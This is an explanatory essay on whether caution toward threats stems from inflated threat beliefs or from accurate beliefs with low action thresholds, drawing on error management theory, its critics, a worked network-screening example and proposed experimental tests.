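# Biased Threat Beliefs and Calibrated Beliefs with Asymmetric Action Thresholds

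## How does a biased threat belief differ from a low threshold for acting?

An agent with a *biased threat belief* overestimates the probability of danger, while an agent with a *low action threshold* estimates that probability accurately but acts defensively even when it is small. The agent may be an animal listening for predators, a person sizing up a stranger or a program screening network traffic. Either trait makes the agent more cautious, so it raises more *false alarms* (acting defensively when there is no threat) and commits fewer *misses* (failing to act when the threat is real). A miss often does far more harm than a false alarm, which makes it worth accepting many false alarms to avoid a few misses.

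Psychologists and evolutionary biologists have long disagreed about whether natural selection gave humans biased threat beliefs or calibrated beliefs with a low threshold for acting. Engineers face the same choice whenever one of a system's errors is worse than the other. They can change what the system learns to predict, or change only how it acts on the prediction. An agent's *threat estimate* is the probability it assigns to another party being hostile, or to a danger being present. Its *action threshold* is the probability of threat above which it takes the defensive action.

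### One decision, two designs

Suppose an AI agent handles requests from other agents, a few of which may be hostile. It can block each agent or let it through. Blocking a harmless agent (a false alarm) costs 1, perhaps from a lost transaction. Letting a hostile one through (a miss) costs 19, and correct decisions cost nothing. The *cost asymmetry*, the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm, is therefore 19.

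Write $p$ for the probability that the other party is hostile. Blocking is a mistake only if the party is harmless, so its expected cost is $(1-p) \times 1$. Letting the party through is a mistake only if it is hostile, so the expected cost of that is $p \times 19$. Blocking is cheaper when $19p > 1-p$, that is, when $p > 1/20$. With letters in place of the numbers, the agent should act when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

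which here is 0.05. Only the ratio of the costs matters: 100 and 1,900 would give the same threshold. The rule also works in the other direction. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, take a case in which false alarms cost four times as much as misses, and the threshold rises to 0.8.

The formula assumes that the agent wants to minimize total loss over many decisions. In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) derives a threshold of 0.25 for carrying an umbrella when carrying it needlessly has a loss of 1 and getting soaked has a loss of 3. He adds that someone who cared only about avoiding the worst outcome would carry the umbrella whenever the chance of rain was above zero. The network agent aims to minimize total loss, as the formula assumes.

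The *odds* of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 0.05 is odds of 1 to 19. The alternative to the agent described so far (the accurate agent) is an inflating agent, which weighs the same evidence and reaches the same odds of hostility, but then multiplies those odds by 19. If the accurate agent's probability of hostility is $p$, the inflating agent's is $19p/(1+18p)$. The inflating agent blocks when its probability exceeds 0.5, which means it considers hostility more likely than not.

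| Accurate estimate | Odds | Odds × 19 | Inflated estimate | Expected cost of blocking | Expected cost of letting through | What both agents do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 to 49 | 19 to 49 | 0.28 | 0.98 | 0.38 | let through |
| 0.05 | 1 to 19 | 19 to 19 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 | either (a tie) |
| 0.10 | 1 to 9 | 19 to 9 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 1.90 | block |

The two agents agree at every probability, not just in the rows chosen. An inflated estimate above 0.5 means inflated odds above 1, and so original odds above 1/19, which is the accurate agent's threshold. An agent could also multiply the odds by 4 and act at odds of 4 to 19 (a probability of about 0.17), and it would block exactly the same parties. Caution can therefore sit entirely in the estimate, entirely in the threshold, or partly in each without changing this one decision. The beliefs still differ, since the inflating agent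 puts the chance that a party is hostile at 68% when it is actually 10%.

### Calibration and the Bayesian benchmark

Two standards of accuracy are in common use for these estimates, and the weaker is *calibration*. An agent is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives probability $p$, a fraction $p$ turn out to be threats. Nobody can check this on a single case. Silva Filho and colleagues reprint a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920. Fifteen of them fell between 40 and 49 percent, and rain followed 8 of those 15, or 53 percent, so those forecasts were slightly too low. Höltgen treats calibration as a matter of counting, in which calibrated predictions over a set of cases add up to the number of events that occur.

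The stronger standard is the *Bayesian benchmark*, the probability that Bayes' rule gives on the available evidence. In odds form, the rule says that the odds of a threat after seeing the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times as likely the evidence is when the threat is real as when it is not.

Suppose 10,000 parties contact the agent and 100 of them are hostile, a *base rate* of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. Some parties ask for login credentials that their task does not require. 55% of hostile parties and 5% of harmless ones do this, so the request has a likelihood ratio of 11. Multiplying the initial odds by 11 gives odds of 11 to 99, or 1 to 9, that a party that asks is hostile, which is a probability of 10%. The counts give the same result, since 55 hostile and 495 harmless parties ask, and 55 is 10% of 550. Of the 9,450 parties that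 do not ask, 45 are hostile, about 0.5%.

Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, proves that an agent minimising its average cost needs nothing from the evidence except this Bayesian probability. The agent uses the costs later, when it picks an action. A *biased belief*, as McKay and Efferson (2010) use the term in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, departs from the Bayesian benchmark systematically and not just by random error. If the benchmark probability that a party is hostile is 10%, an agent that believes 10% is unbiased even if the party proves hostile.

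Calibration is easier to test, but a calibrated agent can still be useless. If exactly 1% of parties are hostile, a forecaster that ignores the credential requests and announces 1% for every party is perfectly calibrated, yet it has no information about any particular party. It lacks *refinement*, the degree to which estimates separate cases that turn out differently. Höltgen and Simeone both use this kind of forecaster as a warning. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) states more generally that the Bayesian predictor is always calibrated, but a calibrated predictor need not be the Bayesian one.

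In the example, the constant forecaster has a higher total loss than the accurate agent. Its forecast never reaches 0.05, so it never blocks anyone, and its 100 misses produce a loss of 1,900. The accurate agent blocks the 550 parties that ask for credentials. Its loss is 1,350, with 495 from false alarms and 855 from the 45 hostile parties it lets through.

The inflating agent's total loss is also 1,350. It estimates 68% for the parties that ask and about 8% for the rest, so it separates the two groups as well as before and blocks the same 550. It keeps its refinement but loses its calibration, since its estimates imply about 1,160 hostile parties among the 10,000, when there are 100. For this decision, losing calibration is plainly better than losing refinement. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) makes the same comparison with rain: a forecaster that is almost always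 right but slightly miscalibrated serves its users better than a calibrated one that always announces 50%. So miscalibration alone is not a sufficient argument against inflated estimates. The inflating agent should be compared with the accurate agent because the accurate agent is both calibrated and informative.

### A probability, a judgement and an action

In the earlier example, the party has a 10% chance of being hostile, and the accurate agent estimates that chance correctly and blocks the party. If the agent also logged the party as "hostile", it would be making an outright judgement, separate from its estimate and its action, and that judgement would be false for nine in ten such parties. Blocking a party the agent considers probably harmless can look incoherent, but it is the right choice when letting a hostile party through would do much more harm than blocking a harmless one. The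 inflating agent's estimate, judgement and action are all consistent, which may be part of the design's appeal.

Philosophers call the graded attitude *credence* and the all-or-nothing one *belief*, and they disagree about how the two are related. *The relationship between belief and credence* (Jackson, 2020) surveys the positions. One is that belief is credence above a threshold. In some versions, that threshold moves with the stakes, so two people with the same credence could differ in what they believe because they have different things to lose. Other philosophers think that even a high credence can fall short of belief. In a case Jackson retells, a phone vanishes from a room that held only Jake and Barbara, and the owner knows only that men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. The probability that Jake took it is about 0.91, yet many philosophers deny that the owner should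 believe he did, because none of the evidence is about Jake in particular.

A judgement about how probable a hypothesis is can also be separated from the decision to act on it. Philosophers of science debated this in the 1950s. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that how sure a scientist must be before accepting a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. A claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin needs more support than a claim that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that the seriousness of a mistake depends on how the hypothesis is used. The probability that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus might be high enough for inoculating pet monkeys but too low for inoculating children. The hypothesis doesn't specify who will get the vaccine,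 so there is no single answer to how serious a mistake would be. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should assign the probability without deciding whether to accept the hypothesis.

Rudner had anticipated this kind of argument. He wrote that anyone who announces that the probability is $p$ has already accepted the hypothesis that it is $p$, so the stakes still matter. He is right that an estimate should be checked more carefully when lives depend on it than when only belt buckles do. But higher stakes are no reason to announce 0.68 when the evidence supports 0.10, so Jeffrey's separation of the estimate from its uses still holds.

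Writers on threat detection have not always distinguished biased beliefs from low thresholds for acting. In *The Paranoid Optimist*, Haselton and Nettle (2006) consider an animal that sees a long, thin object in the grass, which is probably a stick but could be a snake. They define adopting the belief that it is a snake as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". By that definition, the accurate agent believes that every party it blocks is hostile, so the definition does not distinguish the two designs.

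Haselton and Nettle call a decision rule biased if it requires a likelihood ratio other than 1, even when the agent's beliefs are accurate. They take the term from signal detection theory, the mathematical study of telling signals from noise. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025) explains that the theory separates an observer's *sensitivity* (how well the evidence discriminates) from the *criterion* (how much evidence the observer requires). In the network example, with 1% of parties hostile, the accurate agent should block only on evidence with a likelihood ratio above 99/19, about 5.2, so in Haselton and Nettle's vocabulary it has a bias *against* detecting hostility. If the base rate rises to 10% and the costs stay the same, the threshold drops to 9/19, about 0.47, and the accurate agent has a bias *towards* detecting hostility.

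The term *behavioural bias* is clearer when it means that an agent makes one kind of error more often than the other, whatever it believes. Both network agents have a behavioural bias, with 495 false alarms and 45 misses, but only the inflating agent has a biased belief.

### The smoke detector principle

Both sides of the dispute start from an idea of Randolph Nesse, a founder of evolutionary medicine. Smoke alarms go off over burnt toast because an undetected fire is far worse than a needless alarm. In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) applies this reasoning to the body's defences, such as anxiety, pain, vomiting and cough, which usually do little harm when triggered and occasionally save a life. Suppose that fleeing from a noise burns 100 calories and that being caught by a lion is as bad as losing 10,000. If fleeing gives complete protection, it is worthwhile whenever the chance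 of a lion exceeds 100/10,000, or 1%.

Nesse's threshold is the loss from responding divided by the loss from being caught. This is equivalent to the formula above, but it counts the loss from fleeing even when the lion is real. In the network example, if blocking always carries a loss of 1, leaving a hostile party unblocked must carry a loss of 20 for the miss to be 19 worse than blocking. Both formulas then give a threshold of 1/20.

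Nesse infers from the 1% figure that 99% of responses will be false alarms, and that these are normal. The 99% figure strictly applies only to noises right at the threshold. Clearer noises are more often lions, so the share of false alarms among all flights is lower, though it can still be very high. Better information lowers it further without reducing safety. On his website, Nesse recalls that he could not at first believe his own calculations, and he describes the principle as a restatement of Pascal's wager, the argument that a chance of infinite reward makes faith a good bet however doubtful God's existence is.

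The calculation doesn't require an exaggerated probability. An animal that flees at a 1% chance of a lion may have estimated that chance accurately, and some of Nesse's defences don't involve beliefs. McKay and Efferson remark that people cough a great deal because coughing does much less harm than disease. This is no reason to suppose that the body distorts its information.

According to error management theory, natural selection favours minds biased towards the less harmful of two errors, and its proponents have often taken this to cover biased beliefs as well as cautious acts. McKay and Efferson object that, other things being equal, no belief serves an agent better than the Bayesian one. They argue that the rule for acting should account for the harm each error would do, and that a biased estimate can help only if some constraint prevents an accurate one. Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues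 (2013), in *The evolution of error*, grant that an agent with accurate estimates could manage its errors through what they call cautious-action policies. But they think that brains are too limited, and natural selection too crude a process, for that to have been the usual outcome, and that evolution probably biased the estimates themselves.

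## What does error management theory claim, and what do its critics dispute?

Error management theory began as an explanation of why men often read sexual interest into a woman's smile or friendliness (Haselton and Buss, 2000, *Error Management Theory*). Other psychologists had attributed this mistake to upbringing. Haselton and Buss proposed that natural selection had favoured it, because a man who missed a real opportunity lost a chance to reproduce, while a man who courted in vain lost only some time and effort. At the end of the article, they suggested that people might overestimate others' aggressive intentions for a similar reason, since failing to notice an attacker could have been far worse than being too careful.

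### Premises and conclusion

People who judge on imperfect evidence will sometimes be wrong, and with the same evidence they can make one kind of error rarer only by making the other more common. The two errors rarely do equal harm. If one was consistently worse over many generations, ancestors who avoided it left more descendants, even if they made more errors in total, as long as the extra errors did less harm than the ones they avoided. Haselton and Buss conclude that people will have evolved decision rules that favour the less harmful error. They presented this as a theory of *cognitive* biases, although a decision rule can be biased even when the beliefs behind it are accurate.

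Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who began the study of heuristics and biases in the 1970s, judged beliefs by their accuracy and explained systematic errors as side effects of mental shortcuts. Haselton and Buss argue that a systematic error can instead be evidence of which mistake did more harm in the past. Their theory is testable because the bias should change direction where the opposite mistake did more harm. They predicted that women would underestimate men's willingness to commit, since a woman whose partner left could end up raising a child alone. They also predicted that men would not overestimate their own sisters' sexual interest. Their questionnaire results fitted both predictions.

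According to the theory, biases reflect the harm that errors did in ancestral environments, which may differ from the harm they do today. Haselton and Nettle point out that people learn to fear snakes and spiders more readily than cars or electrical outlets, which are now much more dangerous. Two errors will almost never have done exactly equal harm over evolutionary time, so Johnson and colleagues expect such biases to be the norm among animals. They think this difference in harm can explain most known psychological biases, and perhaps all of them.

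### Biases about threats

Many of the biases that Haselton and Nettle discuss concern danger. One is the *sinister attribution error*, the psychologist Roderick Kramer's term for reading hostility towards oneself into other people's trivial actions. For example, someone who leaves an urgent phone message the night before an exam and gets no reply may decide that the other person didn't want to talk, when the message may never have arrived. Kramer found the error more often in people who were new to a group, low in status or under scrutiny. Haselton and Nettle compare these people to a newcomer in an ancestral village, who risked ostracism or a deadly attack by failing to notice other people's ill will.

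People also tend to see agents where there are none. The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie imagines someone who finds twigs in an improbably neat pattern. The twigs may have fallen that way, but if a person arranged them, that person could be a rival and still nearby. Guthrie suggests that belief in gods may be a by-product of this tendency.

Johnson and colleagues also cite an example from international relations. The political psychologist Philip Tetlock argued in 1998 that a state does better to overestimate the chance that other states have aggressive intentions, and to arm in response, than to assume they are harmless and risk an attack. Johnson and colleagues call his method "narrative logic", meaning that he argued in words, without a mathematical model or an experiment.

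| Situation | Less harmful error | More harmful error | Predicted bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sound is approaching | Getting ready too early | Getting ready too late | Underestimating the time to arrival |
| A snake or spider is near | Fearing a harmless one | Not fearing a venomous one | Easily triggered fear |
| A stranger may be dangerous | Fearing a harmless person | Not fearing a hostile person | Easily triggered fear, inferences of danger, or both |
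| A food may be toxic | Avoiding safe food | Eating toxic food | Avoiding any food linked to sickness |
| Something in the surroundings has changed | Watching for someone who isn't there | Missing a hostile person or group | Seeing agents where there are none |
| Others may think badly of oneself | Assuming ill will that isn't there | Missing real ill will | Sinister attribution |
| Another state may be hostile | Arming against a peaceful state | Failing to deter an attack | Overestimating hostile intent |

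### Believing and behaving as if

Only some of the predictions in the last column are about beliefs. Someone who underestimates how long an object will take to arrive has an inaccurate estimate. Someone who avoids a food may know exactly how small the risk is and prefer not to take it. Fear could accompany an accurate estimate or an inflated one. The argument from costs applies equally to all of these cases, so we can't use it to tell which involve a distorted estimate.

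Haselton and Nettle define belief as behaving or reasoning as if something were true, which obscures the difference between a biased belief and a calibrated belief with an asymmetric action threshold. The definition has some merit, because the theory has to cover animals, and selection can act on a belief only through what the animal does.

This definition stretches the word "belief" a long way, though. In Haselton and Nettle's snake example, there are nine sticks for every snake, a false alarm costs 1 unit and a miss costs up to 50. When a miss costs 50, the animal should "adopt the belief" that it sees a snake whenever the likelihood ratio is above about 0.18. It should therefore do so even on some evidence that a stick would be more than five times as likely to produce as a snake would. Haselton and Nettle write that a stick is then over five times as likely as a snake, but this leaves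 out the base rate. With nine sticks for every snake, the odds of a snake at the threshold are about 1 to 50, a probability of roughly 2%. It is sensible for an animal to jump back at a 2% chance of a snake, but it would be odd to say that the animal believes there is one.

McKay and Efferson criticise the definition because Haselton and Nettle had distinguished errors of belief from errors of action only a page earlier. An error of belief was accepting something false, and an error of action was doing something that didn't bring the expected benefit. If believing something just means behaving as if it were true, every cautious act counts as evidence of a cautious belief, and the theory's claim about beliefs becomes true by definition. But elsewhere Haselton and Nettle plainly use "belief" to mean an estimate, as when they argue that an unrealistically optimistic belief about one's prospects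 can be better for an individual than an unbiased one. That is a much stronger claim, and it needs a separate argument.

### Cautious action policies

In *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), McKay and Dennett asked whether natural selection ever favours false beliefs because of their effects. The biases in the table were obvious candidates, and philosophers had already proposed similar ones. Dennett had suggested in 1987 that an animal might do better if it believed it would lose to some rivals it could in fact beat. Stephen Stich argued in 1990 that an omnivore should err on the side of believing that a food is poisonous, because skipping a safe meal does little harm but eating poison may be fatal.

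McKay and Dennett reply that the omnivore can leave the food alone without believing it is poisonous, or having any settled view about it. They call this a *cautious action policy*, "when in doubt, take the precaution". In the terms used so far, the policy sets a low action threshold and leaves the threat estimate unchanged.

They illustrate it with crossing a road. People look before they cross even when they are almost certain that no car is coming, because looking takes a moment and not looking could be fatal. Suppose they had to bet their lives on whether a car is coming. A wrong answer would be fatal either way, so only the probabilities would matter, and they might well bet that there is no car. By Haselton and Nettle's definition, the pedestrian believes that a car is coming when looking and that none is coming when betting. It is simpler to say that the pedestrian gives a car the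 same low probability throughout but faces different consequences for being wrong in the two cases.

Tetlock's states fit this description too. A government that puts the chance of a neighbour's attack at 10% can decide to arm because an attack would be so damaging. The weapons protect it, so an accurate estimate with a low threshold would work just as well as an inflated one. The same goes for Guthrie's twigs. Haselton and Nettle report his proposal that, instead of ignoring the twigs, it is better to "entertain the thought" that someone arranged them and to become more vigilant. A person can do both while thinking that the wind is the more likely cause.

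McKay and Dennett conclude that cautious behaviour is not enough to establish that a belief is distorted, but they do not show that these threat estimates are accurate. Among the candidates for adaptive false belief that they survey, they accept *positive illusions*, such as an inflated view of one's own abilities or prospects, but reject the biases about threats.

Martie Haselton and David Buss replied in a commentary in the same journal. Johnson and colleagues, with Haselton as a co-author, cite it when they explain the proponents' position in more detail. They accept that cautious action policies could work, use the road-crossing example themselves, and concede that the benefit of acting as if a car is coming is "insufficient to identify the cause" of the bias. But they dispute what evolution would actually have produced, since a distorted estimate might have needed fewer resources, worked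 faster, or evolved more easily from existing brains.

This reply is reasonable, because natural selection may not find the best design, but it changes the argument. In 2000, Haselton and Buss argued that minds would evolve biases because some errors are worse than others. If accurate estimates with a low threshold for action would have handled that difference equally well, the case for biased beliefs now depends on what prevented accurate estimates from evolving.

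### From unequal costs to biased beliefs

McKay and Efferson made that dependence explicit. They first separated four things that people call bias, two behavioural and two cognitive, and labelled one of each pair "trivial" and the other "interesting". The accurate and inflating network agents, which block the same parties, show how the four differ.

| Kind of bias | An agent has it if | Accurate agent | Inflating agent |
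|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial behavioural | It takes one action more often than another | Yes: lets 9,450 of 10,000 through | Yes: the same |
| Interesting behavioural | It makes one kind of error more often than another | Yes: 495 false alarms, 45 misses | Yes: the same |
| Trivial cognitive | It considers one possibility more likely than another | Yes: 10% hostile, 90% harmless for a party that asks | Yes: 68% hostile, 32% harmless |
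| Interesting cognitive | Its beliefs depart systematically from what Bayes' rule gives | No | Yes |

The two kinds of behavioural bias can point in opposite directions. Both agents usually let parties through, but most of their errors come from blocking. McKay and Efferson give the example of the actor George Clooney, who might approach most of the women he meets and still miss opportunities more often than he is rebuffed, because so many of the women would have welcomed him. The trivial cognitive bias is harmless, since anyone who thinks the world probably won't end in the next five minutes has it. The two network agents differ only in the last row, and only the bias in that row is a fault that might be explained as an adaptation.

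Unequal costs can produce biased behaviour without biased beliefs. Suppose Clooney will approach a woman if the chance of success is above 1%, and he correctly believes that 2% of women are receptive. He approaches every woman he meets, and 98% of them turn him down. All his errors are failed approaches rather than missed opportunities, even though his beliefs are accurate. This follows from *expected utility theory*, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in 1944. Under this theory, the best action is the one with the best average result when each possible outcome is weighted by its probability. The threshold formula in the previous section applies this theory.

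One type of error can be more common than the other even when both are equally bad. McKay and Efferson imagine an airport guard deciding whether to give a passenger extra screening. The passenger's clothing is about five times as common among terrorists as among other people. The guard takes the base rate into account, treats both errors as equally bad and screens only if the odds of terrorism are above 1. Even if one passenger in ten were a terrorist, which is far too high an estimate, the odds would be only 0.55. The guard therefore screens nobody, and every error is a miss. So a researcher who finds that one error is more common than the other can infer little about beliefs, and little about how bad each error is without knowing the base rate.

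McKay and Efferson argue that if error management theory claims only that it is better to make the less harmful error more often, then it is correct but adds little to expected utility theory. It would add something new by claiming that a biased belief can be adaptive because of the behaviour it produces, but this requires the further premise that the Bayesian belief was unavailable or needed too many resources, perhaps too much neural circuitry. Otherwise there would be no reason for selection to favour a distorted belief.

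Haselton and Nettle did not state such a premise. They reasoned that men who overestimate sexual interest would miss fewer opportunities than men who judge it accurately, and that selection should therefore favour overestimating. The conclusion does not follow, because an agent with fewer misses can still lose more overall through false alarms. In the network example, an agent convinced that every party is hostile would have no misses, but it would block all 9,900 harmless parties and lose 9,900 in total, compared with 1,350 for the accurate agent.

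Haselton and Nettle say that when a sound is approaching, it is better to expect the object too early than too late. McKay and Efferson answer that it is better still to expect it at the right time and to act early. If a rock is three seconds away and dodging takes one second, an animal that knows this can start to dodge after one second and have a second to spare. It gains nothing by believing that the rock is closer. But if some limitation makes the animal's estimates wrong on average, in one direction or the other, estimates that are too early will usually do less harm than estimates that are too late, and selection could favour the early ones.

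McKay and Efferson call error management theory simple and powerful, and they offer the extra premise as a repair. Their argument does not refute the theory, but they insist that its proponents must explain the constraint. In 2010 they wrote that no published version of the theory had mentioned one. In 2013, Johnson and colleagues made such constraints central to their case.

### Biased beliefs and biased outcomes

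In *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, published in the same journal issue, the biologists Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013) drew a related distinction between *cognitive biases*, which they argue can be optimal, and *outcome biases*, which they argue are suboptimal. They were mainly criticising proposals about overconfidence, such as the idea that animals benefit from overestimating their chances in a fight.

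An agent has an outcome bias in this sense when it acts in a way that serves it less well than another policy would have. A behavioural bias is only an imbalance between two kinds of error. The accurate network agent has a behavioural bias but no outcome bias, because no other policy based on the same evidence would have lost less. The inflating agent has a cognitive bias but no outcome bias, because its higher threshold offsets its inflated estimates.

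A distorted belief is therefore harmless only when the decision rule fits it. Suppose an agent multiplied the odds of hostility by 19 and also used the accurate agent's threshold of 0.05. It would count the harm of a miss twice and block any party whose true odds were above 1 to 361. Even parties that do not ask for credentials have odds of about 1 to 209, so it would block all 10,000 parties and lose 9,900. If people evolved exaggerated threat beliefs, they can't also have evolved the low thresholds that suit accurate beliefs, or they would be far too cautious.

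Marshall and colleagues also warn that evidence about cognitive biases is hard to collect, because individuals experience their biases subjectively. They suggest that explaining such biases in evolutionary terms may require studying how the mechanisms behind behaviour evolved and what limits those mechanisms impose. McKay and Efferson had asked for a similar account of constraints.

Boudry, Vlerick and McKay (2014) argue in *Can evolution get us off the hook?* that even an optimal cognitive bias leaves the individual wrong about the world. They use the example of seat belts. Drivers wear them because a crash without one could kill, not because they expect to crash. These drivers are rational because they have weighed a small probability against a large harm. If they instead wore seat belts because they greatly overestimated the chance of a crash, the habit might still save lives, but their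 beliefs would be irrational. Haselton and Nettle describe biases as design features of the mind and consider this a more favourable view of human reasoning. Boudry and colleagues object that inheriting a useful bias does not make a person's judgement rational.

### What remains in dispute

Proponents and critics now agree on three points. When one kind of error is more harmful than another, it is adaptive to make the less harmful one more often. An agent with accurate estimates could do this by adjusting its threshold for action. A distorted estimate can also be adaptive if something rules out an accurate one. The two sides disagree about how often accurate estimates were ruled out, and about what to assume when there is no direct evidence about beliefs.

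Johnson and colleagues argue partly that researchers in many fields have arrived at the same reasoning independently, and that it applies even to organisms without minds. They cite a model of superstitious behaviour by the biologists Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko, which makes no assumptions about beliefs and so covers bacteria as well as people. This is good support for the claim about behaviour, but it doesn't help with the claim about beliefs, because an argument that works equally well for bacteria can't show that an animal with beliefs has distorted ones.

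Johnson and colleagues also argue that people are poor Bayesians, quoting Kahneman and Tversky's claim that man "is not Bayesian at all". If so, this supports the premise that something keeps people from forming Bayesian beliefs. But people could depart from Bayes' rule in any direction, and the theory requires them to err toward caution. Johnson and colleagues note that people tend to give too much weight to very small probabilities and too little to others. That would make people too cautious about very rare dangers but not cautious enough about moderately likely ones.

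Selection might also have produced minds that learn many of their biases. Haselton and Nettle contrast closed systems such as the fear of snakes, which need only a trigger, with open ones in which local experience determines where a bias appears. A still more flexible mind could learn how much evidence to require for each danger, so that its biases reflected the consequences of errors in its own lifetime as well as in its ancestors' lifetimes. But this requirement is a threshold, and a mind that learned it well would not need to exaggerate the danger.

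McKay and Efferson presume the opposite, that evolved minds form the beliefs the evidence supports unless there is reason to think otherwise. They consider this hypothesis simpler because it doesn't require a constraint. They think there is some evidence against it, including studies in which men and women watched the same conversation and the men perceived more sexual interest from the woman. But they allow that both groups may have reasoned accurately even in these studies, since men and women may have had different experiences and so have different but equally justified expectations.

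## Can behaviour show whether the belief or the threshold is biased?

Behaviour alone usually can't show whether the belief or the threshold is biased. The accurate network agent puts the danger at 10% and the inflating one puts it at 68%, but both block the same parties, so their logs would be identical however long they ran. An experimenter has to change the costs or ask a different question to tell the agents apart.

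McKay and Efferson imagine an anthropologist who notices that the people in one place often go on foraging when there is nothing left to find, and rarely stop too early. These observations fit three explanations. The foragers may know that food there grows in clumps, so that one find makes another likely. They may know that leaving food behind is worse for them than an hour of fruitless searching. Or they may overestimate their chances, having inherited this bias from ancestors who could not form a better belief.

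### How weak a belief can be and still lead to action

The threshold formula assumes an agent that always takes the action with the lower expected cost. People and animals are less consistent than that. McKay and Efferson model an agent that sometimes makes the worse choice, but does so less often when the difference in expected payoff is larger. They then work out how high its threat estimate must be before it acts defensively at a chosen rate, such as nine times in ten. Let $z$ be the cost asymmetry, $K$ the chosen rate, and $s$ the agent's sensitivity to expected payoffs (with $s$ near zero, it chooses almost at random). The threat estimate $p$ must satisfy

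$$p > \frac{1}{1+z}\left(1 + \frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{K}{1-K}\right)$$

When $K$ is one half, the logarithm is zero and the formula reduces to $1/(1+z)$, the ordinary action threshold. A higher $K$ requires a higher estimate, because the case for acting has to be strong enough to overcome the noise. The right-hand column below uses the values that McKay and Efferson plot, $K = 0.9$ and $s = 3$.

| Cost asymmetry | Threshold without noise | Estimate needed to act nine times in ten |
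|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

If a missed threat is five times as bad as a false alarm, rather than equally bad, the probability estimate needed for the agent to act nine times in ten falls by 0.58. If it is twenty times as bad, the estimate falls by only another 0.21, to about 8%. At that estimate, the agent considers safety about eleven times as likely as danger. But an observer would see it treat nearly every such case as a threat, and might easily conclude that it believed the threats were real.

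### Three ways to become more cautious

An agent may also be unsure how much is at stake. Suppose the network agent doesn't know what a particular machine is for. If the machine holds sensitive data, a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, and if it doesn't, both errors cost the same. The agent gives a 50% chance that the machine holds sensitive data and a 10% chance that the party asking for access is hostile. McKay and Efferson extend their model to this kind of case. With $q$ for the probability that the asymmetry applies at all, the agent blocks with probability

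$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\{s\,[1-p\,(2+q(z-1))]\}}$$

which is 26% here if $s$ is again 3. Three different changes of mind would each raise that to 57%.

| | Threat estimate ($p$) | Cost asymmetry, if it applies ($z$) | Probability that it applies ($q$) | Chance of blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 10 | 50% | 26% |
| Threat seems likelier | about 17% | 10 | 50% | 57% |
| Misses seem costlier | 10% | 19 | 50% | 57% |
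| Asymmetry seems certain | 10% | 10 | 100% | 57% |
| Threat seems *less* likely, but misses certainly cost more | 5% | 21 | 100% | 57% |

The three quantities affect the choice only through the product $p(2+q(z-1))$, which is 0.65 in the first row and 1.1 in all the others. With the payoffs fixed, we can infer at most this product from a record of choices, not the individual quantities. McKay and Efferson conclude that behaviour leaves the underlying beliefs "radically underdetermined". Even a rise in defensive behaviour doesn't show that the threat estimate went up, because the agent in the last row becomes more cautious despite halving its estimate.

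Only $p$ is a belief about danger. An agent with an exaggerated $z$ or $q$ is also mistaken, but about how bad a miss would be. Error management theorists who find too much caution need to rule out this mistake before they attribute the caution to inflated threat estimates.

### Tests that can tell them apart

One remedy is to make both errors cost the same. Suppose an experimenter pays each network agent the same amount for correctly guessing whether a party that asked for credentials is hostile or harmless. The accurate agent guesses "harmless" and is right 90% of the time. The inflating agent thinks the party is more likely hostile than not, so it guesses "hostile" and is right 10% of the time.

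Equal error costs are not quite enough to show whether the belief or the threshold is biased. McKay and Efferson discuss a 2009 study by Wilke and Barrett of the *hot hand*, the expectation that a run of successes will continue. Participants searched for fruit and other resources in a computer game, and after each attempt predicted whether the next would succeed. Every correct prediction earned the same amount, and neither kind of mistake carried an extra penalty. Participants kept expecting streaks throughout, although the sequences were equivalent to coin tosses.

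Guessing streaks suggests a biased belief but doesn't establish one, even though the equal payments rule out an explanation based on costs. No strategy for predicting coin tosses earns more than any other on average, so a participant who had worked out that the sequence was random could have kept guessing streaks for no particular reason and lost nothing. Choices reveal a biased belief only if the bias loses the participant money.

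McKay and Efferson suggest two ways to arrange that. In one, the experimenter announces that a sequence of 100 events will contain exactly 50 hits. After two hits in a row, 48 of the remaining 98 events are hits, so the chance of another is 49% and a Bayesian would predict a miss. The incentive is fairly weak, since predicting a hit lowers the chance of being right by only about two percentage points. They also suggest flipping two coins in turn, one biased towards heads and the other towards tails. If each coin lands on its favoured side 90% of the time, two flips in a row match only 18% of the time, so people who expect streaks will do very badly.

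An experimenter can also ask for the probability and pay for accuracy. A common scheme charges a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the threat is real and 0 if it isn't. Someone who believes the probability is 10% expects a penalty of 0.09 for saying so and 0.43 for saying 68%. Each agent therefore expects to do best by reporting what it believes, which is 10% for the accurate agent and 68% for the inflating one. This works as long as the answer has no other consequences. For example, someone who thinks a high number will get a dangerous road closed may be willing to exaggerate and accept the penalty.

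Finally, an experimenter can vary the costs and keep the evidence the same. If the stated probability rises with the stakes, the stakes have affected the estimate, or at least what is reported. If it doesn't change, the estimate may still be biased, because a bias that evolved in response to ancestral dangers might inflate every estimate by the same factor, whatever is at stake today. Detecting that kind of bias requires cases in which the experimenter knows the correct probability. Researchers can run all of these tests on AI models as well as on people.

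### Guessing red in Zurich

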